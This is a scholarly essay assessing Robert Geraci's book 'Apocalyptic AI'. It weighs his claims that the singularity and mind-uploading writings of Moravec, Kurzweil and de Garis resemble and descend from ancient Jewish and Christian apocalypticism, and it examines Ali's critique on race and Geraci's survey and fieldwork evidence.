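# Robert Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI" and the claim that singularity narratives are secularized religion

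## Geraci's book and its four claims

*Apocalyptic AI: Visions of Heaven in Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Virtual Reality* is a 2010 book by the religion scholar Robert M. Geraci. It is about a group of popular science books, most of them by roboticists and computer scientists, which predict that machines far more intelligent than people will arrive soon and that people will escape death by copying their minds into computers. Geraci calls this outlook, and the movement around it, Apocalyptic AI. "Apocalyptic" refers here to the ancient Jewish and Christian hope for a perfect world to come, not to a machine that destroys humanity. Geraci (2010) argues that the outlook borrows from those ancient traditions and that it now affects research funding, life in online virtual worlds, and debates among philosophers, legal scholars and theologians.

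### Ancient apocalypses

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) use the religious studies definition of an apocalypse, a written account of divine revelation. They distinguish this from the everyday meaning, the end of the world, whether by God's action, nuclear war or some other cause. Apocalypticism is the belief that the present corrupt world will soon give way to a perfect one. It is one kind of eschatology, the teaching about last things, which also covers judgment and the life to come. Millennialism is the expectation of an age of peace and plenty on earth. The name comes from the Book of Revelation, where Christ reigns for a thousand years before the last judgment.

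In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, an article published the same year as the book, Geraci (2010) lists the ancient writings he uses for the comparison: 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul, 4 Ezra, 2 Baruch and Revelation. They span about four centuries, and each was a response to a particular trouble.

The oldest is 1 Enoch, a collection that Jewish writers began in the third century BCE and expanded over about three hundred years. Greek kings ruled Judea for much of that time, and one part of the collection, an allegory that represents peoples as animals, supports the revolt of the 160s BCE against Antiochus IV, who had banned Jewish observance. Paul wrote in the 50s CE to small groups of converts in Greek and Roman cities. Some of them worried about fellow believers who had died before Christ's return, and others doubted that the dead would rise at all. In 1 Corinthians, Paul replies that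 the dead will rise in imperishable bodies. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch come from around 100 CE, a generation after a Roman army burned Jerusalem and its temple. Both are ostensibly about the earlier destruction by Babylon, and in each a seer asks God why the chosen people suffer while their conquerors prosper. Most scholars date Revelation to the 90s CE. Its author, John, addressed seven churches in what is now western Turkey, whose members were under pressure to honor the Roman emperor as a god. Scholars dispute how much outright persecution they faced.

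Geraci treats the Jewish and Christian texts as similar enough to discuss together. In his summary, their writers all expect God to very soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer, and then set up a purified kingdom. They believe human beings, tainted by sin, can enter it only in new, angelic bodies.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis

Hans Moravec, a longtime roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, founded the modern line of thought. He published a first version of his ideas in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in 1978 and developed them in *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). The central idea is mind uploading, the proposed copying of a person's mind from the brain into a computer. *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon that scans the brain one thin layer at a time, writes a program that simulates each layer, lets the patient check that nothing feels different, and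 then removes the tissue, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on the machine. Moravec regards the result as the same person because he thinks identity lies in a pattern, not in the particular body that carries it.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who built a reading machine for blind people in the 1970s, brought these ideas to a far larger public in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The Singularity is the predicted moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Before him, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had written about such a break in 1958, Irving Good about an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s, and the novelist Vernor Vinge about a "technological singularity" in 1993. Kurzweil added the Law of Accelerating Returns, according to which technology and other orderly systems grow exponentially.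 He treated Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one instance of it.

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who tried to build artificial brains in hardware, wrote *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect" is an artificial intellect of godlike power. De Garis foresees a war between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects, and "Terrans", who want to stop them. He also suggests that the rise of such machines may follow from the laws of physics.

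Views within the group vary. The British engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci counts as a supporting author, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. All of these writers' ideas overlap with transhumanism, the wider movement to overcome human limits of body, mind and lifespan through technology. Geraci classes Apocalyptic AI as one genre of transhumanism. It differs from the rest in that its authors treat biotechnology as a stopgap, which may give people some extra years of health until they can leave biology altogether.

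### From a dissertation to a book

Geraci came to these authors almost by accident. As a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, he wanted to write about religion, science and art together. He chose Christianity, robotics (which looked like fun to learn about) and two contemporary artists, as he recalls in TheoFantastique's interview *Robert Geraci*. He found what looked like whole religious systems in the popular robotics books, first in Moravec's work. In AI and Faith's interview *Professor Robert Geraci Discusses Epic and Alternative Life in AI*, he remembers being "astounded by the kinds of religious promises being made by scientists", and only afterwards noticing that the promises had the structure of ancient apocalyptic theology. Geraci taught at Manhattan College in New York when *Apocalyptic AI* came out and now holds a chair in religion and culture at Knox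 College in Illinois.

Earlier scholars had also found religion in this part of science. The historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), traced Western technology back to medieval Christian hopes of recovering the perfection that Adam lost. In the 1990s, the anthropologist Stefan Helmreich found religious themes in the work of artificial life researchers, who write programs that reproduce and evolve. Two theological articles followed in 2002. Noreen Herzfeld's *Creating in Our Own Image* showed that twentieth-century theologians' accounts of what it means to bear God's image had converged with computer scientists' approaches to making machines in the human image. Antje Jackelén's *The Image of God as Techno Sapiens*, first given as a lecture in 2001 and then printed in the journal *Zygon*, asked whether talk of God's image would still make sense once a "techno sapiens"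 had overtaken *Homo sapiens*. Geraci and Robinson credit Jackelén with describing a technological future that mirrors religious promises about the last things. Geraci's own contribution was to compare the robotics books with one specific body of ancient writing.

Geraci developed the book's claims over several years. His 2006 article *Spiritual Robots* contrasts American and European robotics with Japanese robotics, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas let a machine share in the sacred without any end of the world. The article also coins the term "misembodiment". Ali (2019), in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, quotes the term and explains that the uploaded mind still needs a computer to house it, but the human body no longer matters. Geraci's 2008 article, also titled *Apocalyptic AI*, names three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the world, desire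 for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. The book adds a fourth element, dualism, which underlies the other three and divides the world into a good side (mind, machine, virtual) and a bad side (body, biology, physical). Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on the 2008 article to describe the paradise that Moravec and Kurzweil imagine.

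The book has five chapters, whose titles stand on the publisher's page for Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI*.

- "Apocalyptic AI" makes the comparison between the ancient texts and the robotics books.
- "Laboratory Apocalypse" turns to roboticists, above all Moravec, and to science fiction, and argues that the promises help to bring in public and private money for research.
- "Transcending Reality" reports fieldwork in Second Life, an online world where people meet through virtual bodies and where, Geraci argues, many residents have taken up the outlook as their own.
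- "'Immaterial' Impact of the Apocalypse" follows the ideas into debates about whether machines could be conscious, whether robots should have rights, and how people might live beside them.
- "The Integration of Religion, Science, and Technology" argues that a movement which joins all three so successfully is a problem for scholars who think of religion and science as separate or at war.

Giulio Prisco, one of the book's earliest reviewers, is a transhumanist whose essays Geraci quotes and whose circle in Second Life Geraci observed. In *Book Review*, Prisco (2010) called Geraci a friendly observer and liked the book very much, but objected to the weight it puts on dualism. He regards brains and bodies as good machines that engineers can improve on, and knows few transhumanists who hate them. The objection matters because Geraci treats dualism as the source of the other elements.

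### Four claims

Geraci's argument contains four claims, which often appear in the same sentence. Each requires different evidence, and a reader can accept some and reject the rest.

One of the four claims is about resemblance. In a passage of the book that Prisco quotes, Geraci writes that the movement's promises are "almost identical" to those of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypticism. Anyone with both sets of texts can check this. The main danger is selective comparison, because two long bodies of writing will agree somewhere if readers can choose where to look. The differences therefore have to count as well.

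Geraci claims that singularity narratives descend from Jewish and Christian apocalypticism, as well as resembling it. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* calls beliefs in uploading and transcendent machines "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs", and Geraci and Robinson write that Moravec and Kurzweil "borrow their structure" from apocalypticism. Resemblance alone can't establish this, because people who dread death might imagine a deathless world and a better body without any influence from Revelation. Evidence of descent would include what writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil read, how they grew up, and which intervening books carried the pattern. A comparison with countries that lack the apocalyptic inheritance would also help, and the Japanese case serves this purpose. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds from a study of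 ancient Christianity, but holds that one can see in retrospect how the wish arose from it. This is weaker support than the wording of the claim suggests, and the book's method does little to strengthen it. According to Ali, Geraci works "on a synchronic basis", tracing the links among laboratories, novels, games and governments at one period, which is a much better way to find out where an idea has spread than where it came from.

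The claim about influence concerns the spread of the ideas. Geraci gathered a good deal of ordinary historical evidence for it, such as conference volumes, reports to Congress, surveys of readers and interviews. Even if this evidence fully proved the claim, it would not support the other three. An official may cite Kurzweil on nanotechnology for reasons that have nothing to do with salvation, and a belief can influence a budget whether or not it has religious origins.

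Lastly, Geraci claims that the ideas work as a religion for those who hold them. The Dish's *Tech Transcendentalism* (2011) quotes Geraci on "the emergence of a genuine religious tradition". Evidence for this claim has to show that the belief gives people things such as a sense of purpose, a community, or comfort about death. The claim also depends on how religion is defined. Geraci uses the definition of the historian of religions David Chidester, for whom religion is the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups easily meet this definition, since their declared aim is to become superhuman. A definition that required gods or worship would exclude most of them, and the groups generally prefer the words "philosophical" and "scientific". Prisco is an exception, who thought "this is a powerful new religion" on joining a transhumanist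 mailing list in the late 1990s but kept quiet about it for fear of expulsion.

None of the four claims is that the predictions are false. Geraci (2011) states in the blog post *unending publicity* that his writings "are not generally intended to evaluate the likelihood" of what Kurzweil and Moravec promise, though he shows some private doubt about part of it in the same post. He also does not mean "religious" as an insult. In another post, from July 2011, he replies to transhumanists who resent the label that religion is a tool and, like other tools, "not inherently evil". He praises the Apocalyptic AI authors for their intellectual honesty in stating their spiritual aims.

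This neutrality has limits. Geraci also calls the movement an "authentic fake", Chidester's phrase for fraudulent practices that serve real religious functions, and "fraudulent" is hard to read as neutral. He also has a political worry. Popular science books influence which research the public will pay for, so he wants the religious reasons in them debated openly, whether or not the forecasts come true.

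## Comparing the robotics books with ancient apocalypses

Geraci's book added dualism to the three marks in his 2008 article (alienation, a new world and new bodies) and treated it as their source. Someone who thinks the mind is stuck in an inferior body will feel out of place in the world and long for a better one. But dualism is the poorest match of the four between the robotics books and the ancient apocalypses.

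### Dualism

In 4 Ezra, an angel tells the seer that God made two worlds, the present one, full of sorrow, and another still to come. In Revelation, God's people face the beast and its followers. The ancient division is thus between two ages and between two sides in a moral war. In the robotics books, as Geraci and Robinson summarize them, the division is between mind and body, or software and hardware. Moravec even keeps the word "soul", which he places "in the abstract relationships represented, not the mechanics of how they are encoded", in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*.

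Paul comes nearest to the idea that the mind is worth more than the body when he writes that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God. But he objects to flesh because it sins and decays, and he goes on to promise another body. Plato is a more obvious source for the idea. Christianity absorbed a good deal of Plato, so the idea may still have reached Moravec through churches, but it isn't distinctively apocalyptic.

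Prisco, a transhumanist, also rejects the charge of extreme dualism. He thinks it belongs to a "simplified, black and white" caricature of his movement, whose members mostly see shades of grey. He regards the brain as a physical system, so in his view a mind could move to a computer without a soul leaving the body, just as a song can move from vinyl to a hard disk.

Prisco's objection is correct as a point about metaphysics, since Moravec's pattern view of identity is a form of materialism. But Geraci's dualism is largely about value, or which half of each pair is worth keeping. Prisco seems to concede more of this than he notices when he looks forward to "much better physical supports for our minds", because a support can be replaced. His objection is more effective against the idea that the other marks follow from dualism. The three marks of 2008 do not depend on the fourth, because a materialist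 who feels no contempt for the body can still hate forgetting and dying.

### Alienation, the new world and the new body

Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. In Geraci's summary, he and Kurzweil complain that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think in. In a remarkably similar passage of 4 Ezra, the seer wishes that the dust had never produced a mind, because the mind grows up with us and we suffer from knowing that we will perish. But Ezra then envies the animals because no judgment awaits them. His fear is of punishment, whereas Moravec objects to the loss of what a person knew and could do. The ancient writers also had human enemies, above all Rome, while the roboticists have no oppressors and object only to the limits of human biology.

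The end of Revelation is the natural example of a perfect new world. John sees a new heaven and a new earth in which nobody mourns or dies. Moravec's counterpart is the "Mind Fire", the spread of machine intelligence across the universe. In *The Senses Have No Future* he describes a wavefront of robots that turns raw matter into machinery for further expansion and leaves behind a subtler world, "with less action and more thought". He considers this an improvement, as he explains in his 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, because only a tiny fraction of matter now does anything interesting, whereas in a mature cyberspace every bit would take part in a relevant computation or store something useful. Kurzweil writes of the universe "waking up", as "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

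In both the robotics books and the ancient apocalypses, the whole cosmos changes, not only human society. But they differ greatly in what happens to evil. In Revelation, John has the wicked thrown into a lake of fire. Moravec expects that "antisocial software would sell poorly" and that manufacturers will soon stop making it, and his robots go on competing with one another at the frontier. In 4 Ezra and Revelation, judgment is much of the point of the ending, because it answers the question of why good people suffer. None of Geraci's four marks is about judgment, and including it would have produced a weaker resemblance.

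The last of the four marks, transformed people, supports the comparison best. Paul's imperishable bodies have a parallel in 2 Baruch, where the righteous become like angels and equal to the stars. In the robotics books, uploaded minds first live in robots and later do without them, because in a virtual environment, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". Both ancient and modern writers expect people to enter the new world in a superior body suited to it, which is a more specific idea than survival after death.

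Moravec and Kurzweil also expect the dead to come back, as simulations so precise that the copy is as good as the original. In his 1978 *Analog* article, Moravec had already suggested that a machine society could carry along the information in our minds and genes and one day reconstitute "a whole human community". In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he argues that future minds will have so much computing power to spare that they will replay human history many times over, and that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays. In 2 Baruch, by contrast, the dead return because God owes them justice. The earth gives them back unchanged, so that the living can recognize them, and God alters their appearance only afterwards.

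### Two stages and a fixed outcome

In Revelation, the end comes in two stages, the thousand-year reign and then the destruction of the old world. In 4 Ezra's harsher version, the messiah reigns for four hundred years, then he and everyone else die, and the new world begins after seven days of silence. The first stage usually brings peace and plenty, which Thelot illustrates with Isaiah's much older lines about swords beaten into plowshares and the wolf living with the lamb.

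Moravec's future also has two stages. Robots first do all the work, and people enjoy a "comfortable tribalism" that Geraci likens to the Garden of Eden. Robots then replace biological life. Moravec writes in *The Senses Have No Future* that humans can turn themselves into robots or "retire into obscurity". In Dike Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec sees "no alternative but retirement" and hopes only that people will handle it gracefully. Geraci and Robinson find "obvious influence" here. An odd detail shared by two traditions is better evidence of borrowing than a broad hope for a better world, but this one has a simpler explanation. If machines improve gradually, they will be good enough to do people's jobs before they are good enough to replace people, and anyone who thinks that through will arrive at two stages.

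The ancient writers also regard the outcome as settled. An angel tells Ezra that God has measured and numbered the times and will do nothing until the measure is full. In the robotics books, evolution or Kurzweil's Law of Accelerating Returns settles the outcome instead. Unlike God's plan, though, a growth curve doesn't come with a promise that things will end well for the faithful. The robotics writers have to add the happy ending themselves, and one of them leaves it out.

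### De Garis's war

In *The Artilect War*, a short conference paper that shares its title with his book, de Garis starts by comparing the processing speeds of a human brain and an asteroid-sized computer. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, each with about 10<sup>4</sup> connections that signal at up to 10 bits per second, which gives 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second. He estimates that the computer, storing one bit per atom, could process 10<sup>52</sup> bits per second, or 10<sup>36</sup> times as many as the brain. He grants that raw speed isn't intelligence and expects neuroscience to provide what else is needed.

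De Garis predicts a war over these artilects. Terrans fear that artilects may come to regard people as pests, and they can be sure of stopping them only by acting before the machines exist, so they plan a first strike. Cosmists, who want to build artilects, foresee this and arm themselves. To estimate the toll, de Garis extends a graph of deaths in major wars, from about one million in the Napoleonic Wars to 50 to 100 million in the Second World War, and arrives at billions by the late twenty-first century, which he calls "gigadeath". When he asks lecture audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects, they split roughly in half.

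De Garis fits some of Geraci's marks very well. He complains that people live "a puny 80 years" in a universe billions of years old, expects godlike minds to spread through the cosmos, and calls Cosmism a "scientist's religion". In a draft of *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) writes that the prospect of building these minds fills him with "religious awe". He also describes a final battle between two camps, which Moravec and Kurzweil do not.

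But most human beings don't get into de Garis's new world. A third group, the Cyborgs, hopes to become artilects by adding components to their brains, and de Garis thinks this would make matters worse. He says a grain of sugar has trillions of times the potential computing capacity of a brain, so a mother who added one to her baby's head would have an artilect with a human face. He expects Terrans to hate it even more because it would be hard to recognize. His account therefore includes transformed people, as the ancient apocalypses do, but their transformation doesn't save anyone.

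De Garis does not say which side is good. Cosmists see Terrans as god-killers, Terrans see Cosmists as species-killers, and he calls himself publicly Terran and privately Cosmist. He lies awake looking for a way to avoid the war and hasn't found one. The models he cites come from recent history. He compares the dispute to the one between capitalism and communism, and when he explains what genocide means to him, he mentions that his second wife's mother died at Auschwitz. His claim of inevitability is also shaky, because he wrote the book so that humanity could still choose to stop people like himself.

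De Garis's scenario still resembles Moravec's in one respect. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted that in both, the machines or their builders leave for space while unmodified people keep the earth. In Moravec's version, this brings a period of calm. Geraci cites de Garis as believing that the rise of the machines is inevitable and morally good, which accurately describes the Cosmist views he holds in private but omits the Terran position he takes in public.

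### From resemblance to descent

The resemblance is therefore strong for the new body and the remade cosmos, moderate for alienation, and weak for dualism. Judgment is missing from the robotics books. Geraci also claims that the modern books got the shared ideas from the ancient tradition.

Part of Geraci's evidence is the writers' own language. Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and discusses the need for a new religion. Geraci also argues that popular science authors, nearly all of whom reject God, use themes of salvation to give their books cultural authority. In a passage that Ali quotes, he says the entire Jewish and Christian legacy is "available to modern writers". Modern writers can certainly draw on that legacy, but they can also draw on Plato, science fiction and the fear of death.

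The comparison with Japan is better evidence. In Shinto, a sacred power called kami can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured things. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton for the celebrations of Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that robots have the buddha-nature. Geraci warns against reading too much into this, because in Mori's Buddhism everything has the buddha-nature, and Mori doubts we can be sure that a robot will ever be conscious. But if robots are already part of the sacred order, people don't need them as a way out of this world. Geraci concludes that a society's religious background affects what its people hope for from machines.

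That is plausible, but it doesn't show descent. Geraci compares a few American authors' predictions with Japanese rituals, public attitudes and books that describe robotics, whose authors, he says, are not necessarily religiously motivated. The countries also differ in industry, labor and politics. Japan has hopes for a coming age too, since Buddhists there have long awaited a future Buddha, Miroku. A stronger test would be whether Japanese futurists, who had the same chips and Moore's Law, came up with mind uploading independently.

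Geraci's argument about Moravec and Kurzweil has the same form as an older, disputed argument by the German philosopher Karl Löwith. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is Christian eschatology without God. According to Löwith, the Greeks saw history as a cycle, and the idea that it moves toward a goal came from the Bible. Hegel and Marx kept the goal when they gave up the theology. In Marx, the proletariat becomes the chosen people and the revolution becomes the last judgment.

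Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that such a claim resembles an accusation of theft. The accuser has to identify the stolen goods, show that they belonged to the first owner, and show that the second party took them. He thought Löwith failed at the start, because eschatology expects an event that breaks into history from outside, while progress extends into the future something people are already doing. Progress also had its own sources, such as astronomy, which depends on observations accumulated over many generations. Blumenberg accepted that theories of progress later grew into explanations of history as a whole. Christianity had taught people to expect such an explanation, and after it lost its authority, modern thinkers "reoccupied" the empty position with their own ideas.

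By this standard Kurzweil is a mixed case. His curves start from chips that companies already make, which is progress in Blumenberg's sense, but they lead to a moment beyond which nobody can foresee anything, and that looks a lot like an interruption from outside. Uploading is easier to classify. Whether death is final is an old question, and Moravec answers it with brain scans and simulation, which no ancient apocalypse contains. If only the question came from Christianity, that would also explain why, as Geraci admits, nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity. The question isn't unique to Christianity either. Gilgamesh looked for a way to escape death long before anyone wrote 1 Enoch, and Chinese alchemists tried to make an elixir of immortality.

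The ideas in the robotics books could still descend from religious ones, but proving it would require tracing them through the readers and writers who passed them on. Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker, taught that people have a religious duty to resurrect their ancestors by scientific means. A documented line of influence from Fedorov to Moravec would be stronger evidence than any number of parallels.

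### Ali on race and Islam

Ali thinks Geraci overlooked one such link, Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Historians often treat Joachim as a source of modern ideas of progress, and the physicist Richard Jones thinks Kurzweil's title *The Age of Spiritual Machines* echoes him. Joachim also shared the crusaders' outlook and identified Saladin, the Muslim ruler who retook Jerusalem, as an Antichrist figure. Columbus held Joachimite views and hoped to win Jerusalem back. So the tradition that Geraci describes as a hope for new bodies and a new world was also, for centuries, about a war with Muslims. Ali complains that Geraci mentions the Antichrist without saying who the Antichrist was supposed to be, and discusses the Islamic world only as a source of ideas about alchemy and artificial humans.

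Ali's other complaint is about race. He found two references to it in the works by Geraci that he consulted. Geraci writes that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks who "we" are, given that the movement is mostly white, male and Western. He also asks how Geraci can discuss leaving the human body behind without mentioning skin, one of the main markers of race.

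Ali then turns to existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent ruin. He connects it to what he calls "White Crisis", the anxiety that arises when nonwhite people challenge white dominance. In his account, Europeans once reserved the category of the human for themselves and treated others as subhuman. As those others won recognition as human, the division shifted to one between the merely human and the transhuman. Talk of existential risk, he argues, makes this shift seem urgent and casts a mostly white group of experts as humanity's saviors from a danger arguably of their own making. One of his examples is "Earth's Guardians", a 2017 feature in the British edition of *Wired* that pictured six people, all white Europeans. Ali hedges the argument, calling the strategy possibly "merely rhetorical" and speaking of "contribution rather than causation".

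The historical part of Ali's argument is well supported, and it shows that Geraci's picture of apocalypticism is too peaceful. The evidence about membership shows who has taken part in the discussion. Neither shows that talk of extinction serves to protect white dominance. To show that, Ali would need writers who connect the two, or a record of concern about AI rising and falling with racial conflict. The timing he offers doesn't help, because his examples of White Crisis literature date from 1920, 1966 and 2017, and almost any modern idea appeared within a few decades of one of them. De Garis's draft contains sweeping judgments about cultures. He calls Japan feudal and socially backward, but he is nearly as rude about Australia, where he grew up. This looks more like an intellectual's snobbery than a defense of whiteness. Ali's argument also depends on the claim that Apocalyptic AI descends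 from Joachim, so it has the same gap as Geraci's.

Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, makes the bolder claim that AI should be thought of "as white supremacy", not merely as its tool. He starts from the jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the main concepts of the modern theory of the state are secularized theological ones, and argues that whiteness, in the form of AI, is trying to occupy the "God-spot" at the top of the chain of being. This is oddly close to Blumenberg, since the position stays the same while its occupant changes. But Ali supports his argument mainly by drawing on other theorists, and he drops much of the earlier caution.

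Geraci didn't contest the 2019 critique. He and Robinson published it in the symposium they introduced and called it a "powerful remonstrance". They agreed that Geraci's analysis "misses the history and politics of race and colonialism", but did not answer the critique point by point.

Geraci had already begun to look beyond the West. In 2010 he wrote that scholars had "no idea" how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there, and his book *Temples of Modernity* (2018) examined Hinduism, nationalism and transhumanism among scientists in South India. Ali cites the book, so it can't be a reply to Ali, but it does bear on whether singularity beliefs descend from apocalyptic religion. If Kurzweil's writing persuades Indian engineers with no apocalyptic upbringing, then a person can hold these beliefs without that background, even if it took someone with it to think of them.

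## Interviews, surveys and public records

In the introduction to *Apocalyptic AI*, quoted at length by a reader on Goodreads, Geraci calls the book "an anthropological, not a theological work". Besides reading the robotics books, he visited a robotics laboratory, surveyed hobbyists, spent years in an online world and collected government documents. This material bears on his claims that the ideas have had influence and that they work as a religion.

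### Roboticists and hobbyists

Moravec had worked at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute for years, so it was the most likely place for his ideas to have influenced roboticists. Many of the people Geraci met on his visit told him that the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil had never come up in conversation. Yet a good number of the older professors had known Moravec, and plenty of people there had read *Mind Children*. Most of the graduate students had arrived after Moravec left, though quite a few knew about uploading from science fiction. Geraci also held a seminar at the institute, where faculty and students generally agreed that science fiction had brought these ideas into robotics.

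Geraci concludes that the apocalyptic imagination keeps "a low profile despite permeating many robotics communities". A simpler reading is that roboticists had heard of the ideas and had little use for them. He himself writes that Western robotics research, for the most part, "does not and cannot depend upon" these ideas, and he later told AI and Faith that "serious" roboticists largely ignored Moravec at first. If silence counts as a sign of hidden influence, it's hard to say what evidence from Carnegie Mellon could have counted against his conclusion.

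The book also argues that apocalyptic promises help laboratories win money. According to Augsburg University's course notes, *Geraci Introduction and Ch. 1*, Geraci contrasts the success of such appeals with the physicist Steven Weinberg's failure to win funding for a particle accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider. The comparison is poor because Congress canceled the collider in 1993 after its estimated cost had more than doubled to about $11 billion, and no robotics laboratory was asking for anything close to that.

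Geraci recruited robotics hobbyists for his survey through the website robots.net and elsewhere. Thirty percent of respondents had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, most often by Moravec or Kurzweil. His article doesn't give the number of respondents or the wording of the questions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. The main problem is that respondents chose themselves, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed. Someone who has read Kurzweil is more likely to answer a survey about such books than someone who has never heard of him, and this may have raised the figure by an unknown amount.

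People can also read a book without believing it. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer, knows the Singularity books well and opposes them, complaining that they are as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture are in evangelical bookstores. To measure belief, Geraci would have had to ask the hobbyists whether they expected uploading to work, how soon, and whether that expectation affected what they did.

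### Second Life

Geraci joined Second Life in 2007, after his wife, also a scholar of religion, had gone in to see whether people were building churches there and found that they were. That year he attended a seminar there on transhumanism and religion. Cannon (2007), in *Contemplating Posthumanity in Second Life*, recalls that one of the speakers was a Mormon transhumanist who appeared as an avatar called Ahman Hax. The following March, the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Sophrosyne's Saturday Salon* (2008) listed Geraci, under his avatar's name, Soren Ferlinghetti, as the guest speaker at a discussion of religion and avatars.

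Anthropologists often take part in what they study to learn what a group's words mean to its members. But Geraci met these transhumanists mainly at events about religion, which would have attracted the ones most interested in it.

In 2008 Geraci watched some of them found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which aimed to make mind uploading possible and to offer a religion based on science. Prisco (2014), in *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci*, lists himself among the founders, along with the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the biotechnology entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt. They announced the Order at a Second Life conference on the future of religions and held a launch ceremony in the fantasy game World of Warcraft.

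The Order is the best evidence in the book that some people tried to turn these ideas into a religion. It didn't last. The founders never agreed on the core concepts, and Prisco concluded that "fast design-by-committee doesn't work for new religions". Several members regrouped as the Turing Church. In 2014 Prisco still called the movement "very small" and asked Geraci what its members had done wrong. Geraci, who had started as an observer of the movement, advised him that new religions take time and that people who don't want to follow leaders "must all be leaders".

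Geraci also surveyed Second Life's residents. Engadget's *Survey*, a notice inviting readers to take part in his second round, reports that 20 percent of respondents in the first would find Second Life an attractive alternative to earthly life if they could upload their minds into it. The notice gives no sample size. Four out of five of these volunteers did not find the idea attractive, although the publisher's description of the book calls Apocalyptic AI "the ideology of choice for online gamers".

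Geraci (2012), in *Video Games and the Transhuman Inclination*, cites Edward Castronova's finding that 22 percent of players of EverQuest, a game of elves and dragons, would live in its fictional world if they could. This is very close to the figure for Second Life, which suggests that many people answer such questions by thinking about how much they enjoy the game, not about salvation.

The same article reports a survey of committed transhumanists, whom Geraci recruited on the mailing lists of the Order and the Turing Church, two groups that hoped for mind uploading. Thirty-five people answered, and he dropped two who said they were not transhumanists. Only 51 percent of the other 33, or about 17 people, liked the idea of uploading themselves into World of Warcraft or a similar game.

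In a reader poll on a transhumanist institute's website (IEET, 2012), 34.8 percent said that after death they would prefer cryonics (freezing the body in the hope of reviving it later), 27.7 percent preferred uploading, and 24.1 percent would accept either. These readers also chose to take part, but their answers support Prisco's objection that transhumanists don't generally despise the body.

Geraci has better evidence about the people who built Second Life. Its founder, Philip Rosedale, told a journalist that there is "a reasonable argument" that people will leave their bodies behind by uploading into virtual reality. John Lester, who had worked at the company, told Geraci that "everyone had read Kurzweil" and that the staff often talked about transhumanism. These are firsthand accounts, and the company was clearly interested in the ideas, but it remains unclear whether any feature of Second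 Life would have been different without that interest. Sheldon Pacotti, the lead writer of *Deus Ex*, a game about human augmentation, also knew the work of Moravec and Kurzweil. He used their ideas in the plot but remained a skeptic, having noticed "just how neatly their futurist timelines align with their own life expectancies".

### Congress, engineers and Singularity University

Most of the government evidence concerns nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce sponsored a conference on combining it with biotechnology, computing and neuroscience. Mihail Roco, the foundation's senior adviser on nanotechnology, and Bainbridge, one of its program directors, edited the proceedings. They argued in their introduction that enhancing human performance should be a national priority. According to Geraci,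 Bainbridge implied in a later volume that technology would eventually offer immortality and that science would drive out religion by providing real rewards instead of consolation.

Bainbridge also helped found the Order of Cosmic Engineers, so he appears in Geraci's evidence twice, as a member of the movement and as a sign of its influence on government. A well-placed enthusiast can accomplish a good deal, but the case would be stronger if officials with no such commitment had taken up the ideas. The foundation also doesn't necessarily share the hopes of the people it pays. Geraci announced in July 2011, on the blog page headed *worst news in robotics...ever*, that it was funding his own research on transcendence in video games.

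In 2003 Congress invited Kurzweil to testify in favor of a bill on nanotechnology research. He told the members that human beings are "not staying with the limitations of biology". Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. But the testimony, at least, came too late to explain the increase. Federal spending on nanotechnology had already risen from about $460 million in 2001 to about $860 million in 2003, and President Bush signed the bill only that December. The bill's supporters also had ordinary reasons to back it, such as new materials, faster chips and foreign competition.

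The ideas appear in one provision of the law, which requires the research program to consider ethical and social concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. The ideas did affect a decision here, but lawmakers treated them as a worry, which is not how Kurzweil was presenting them.

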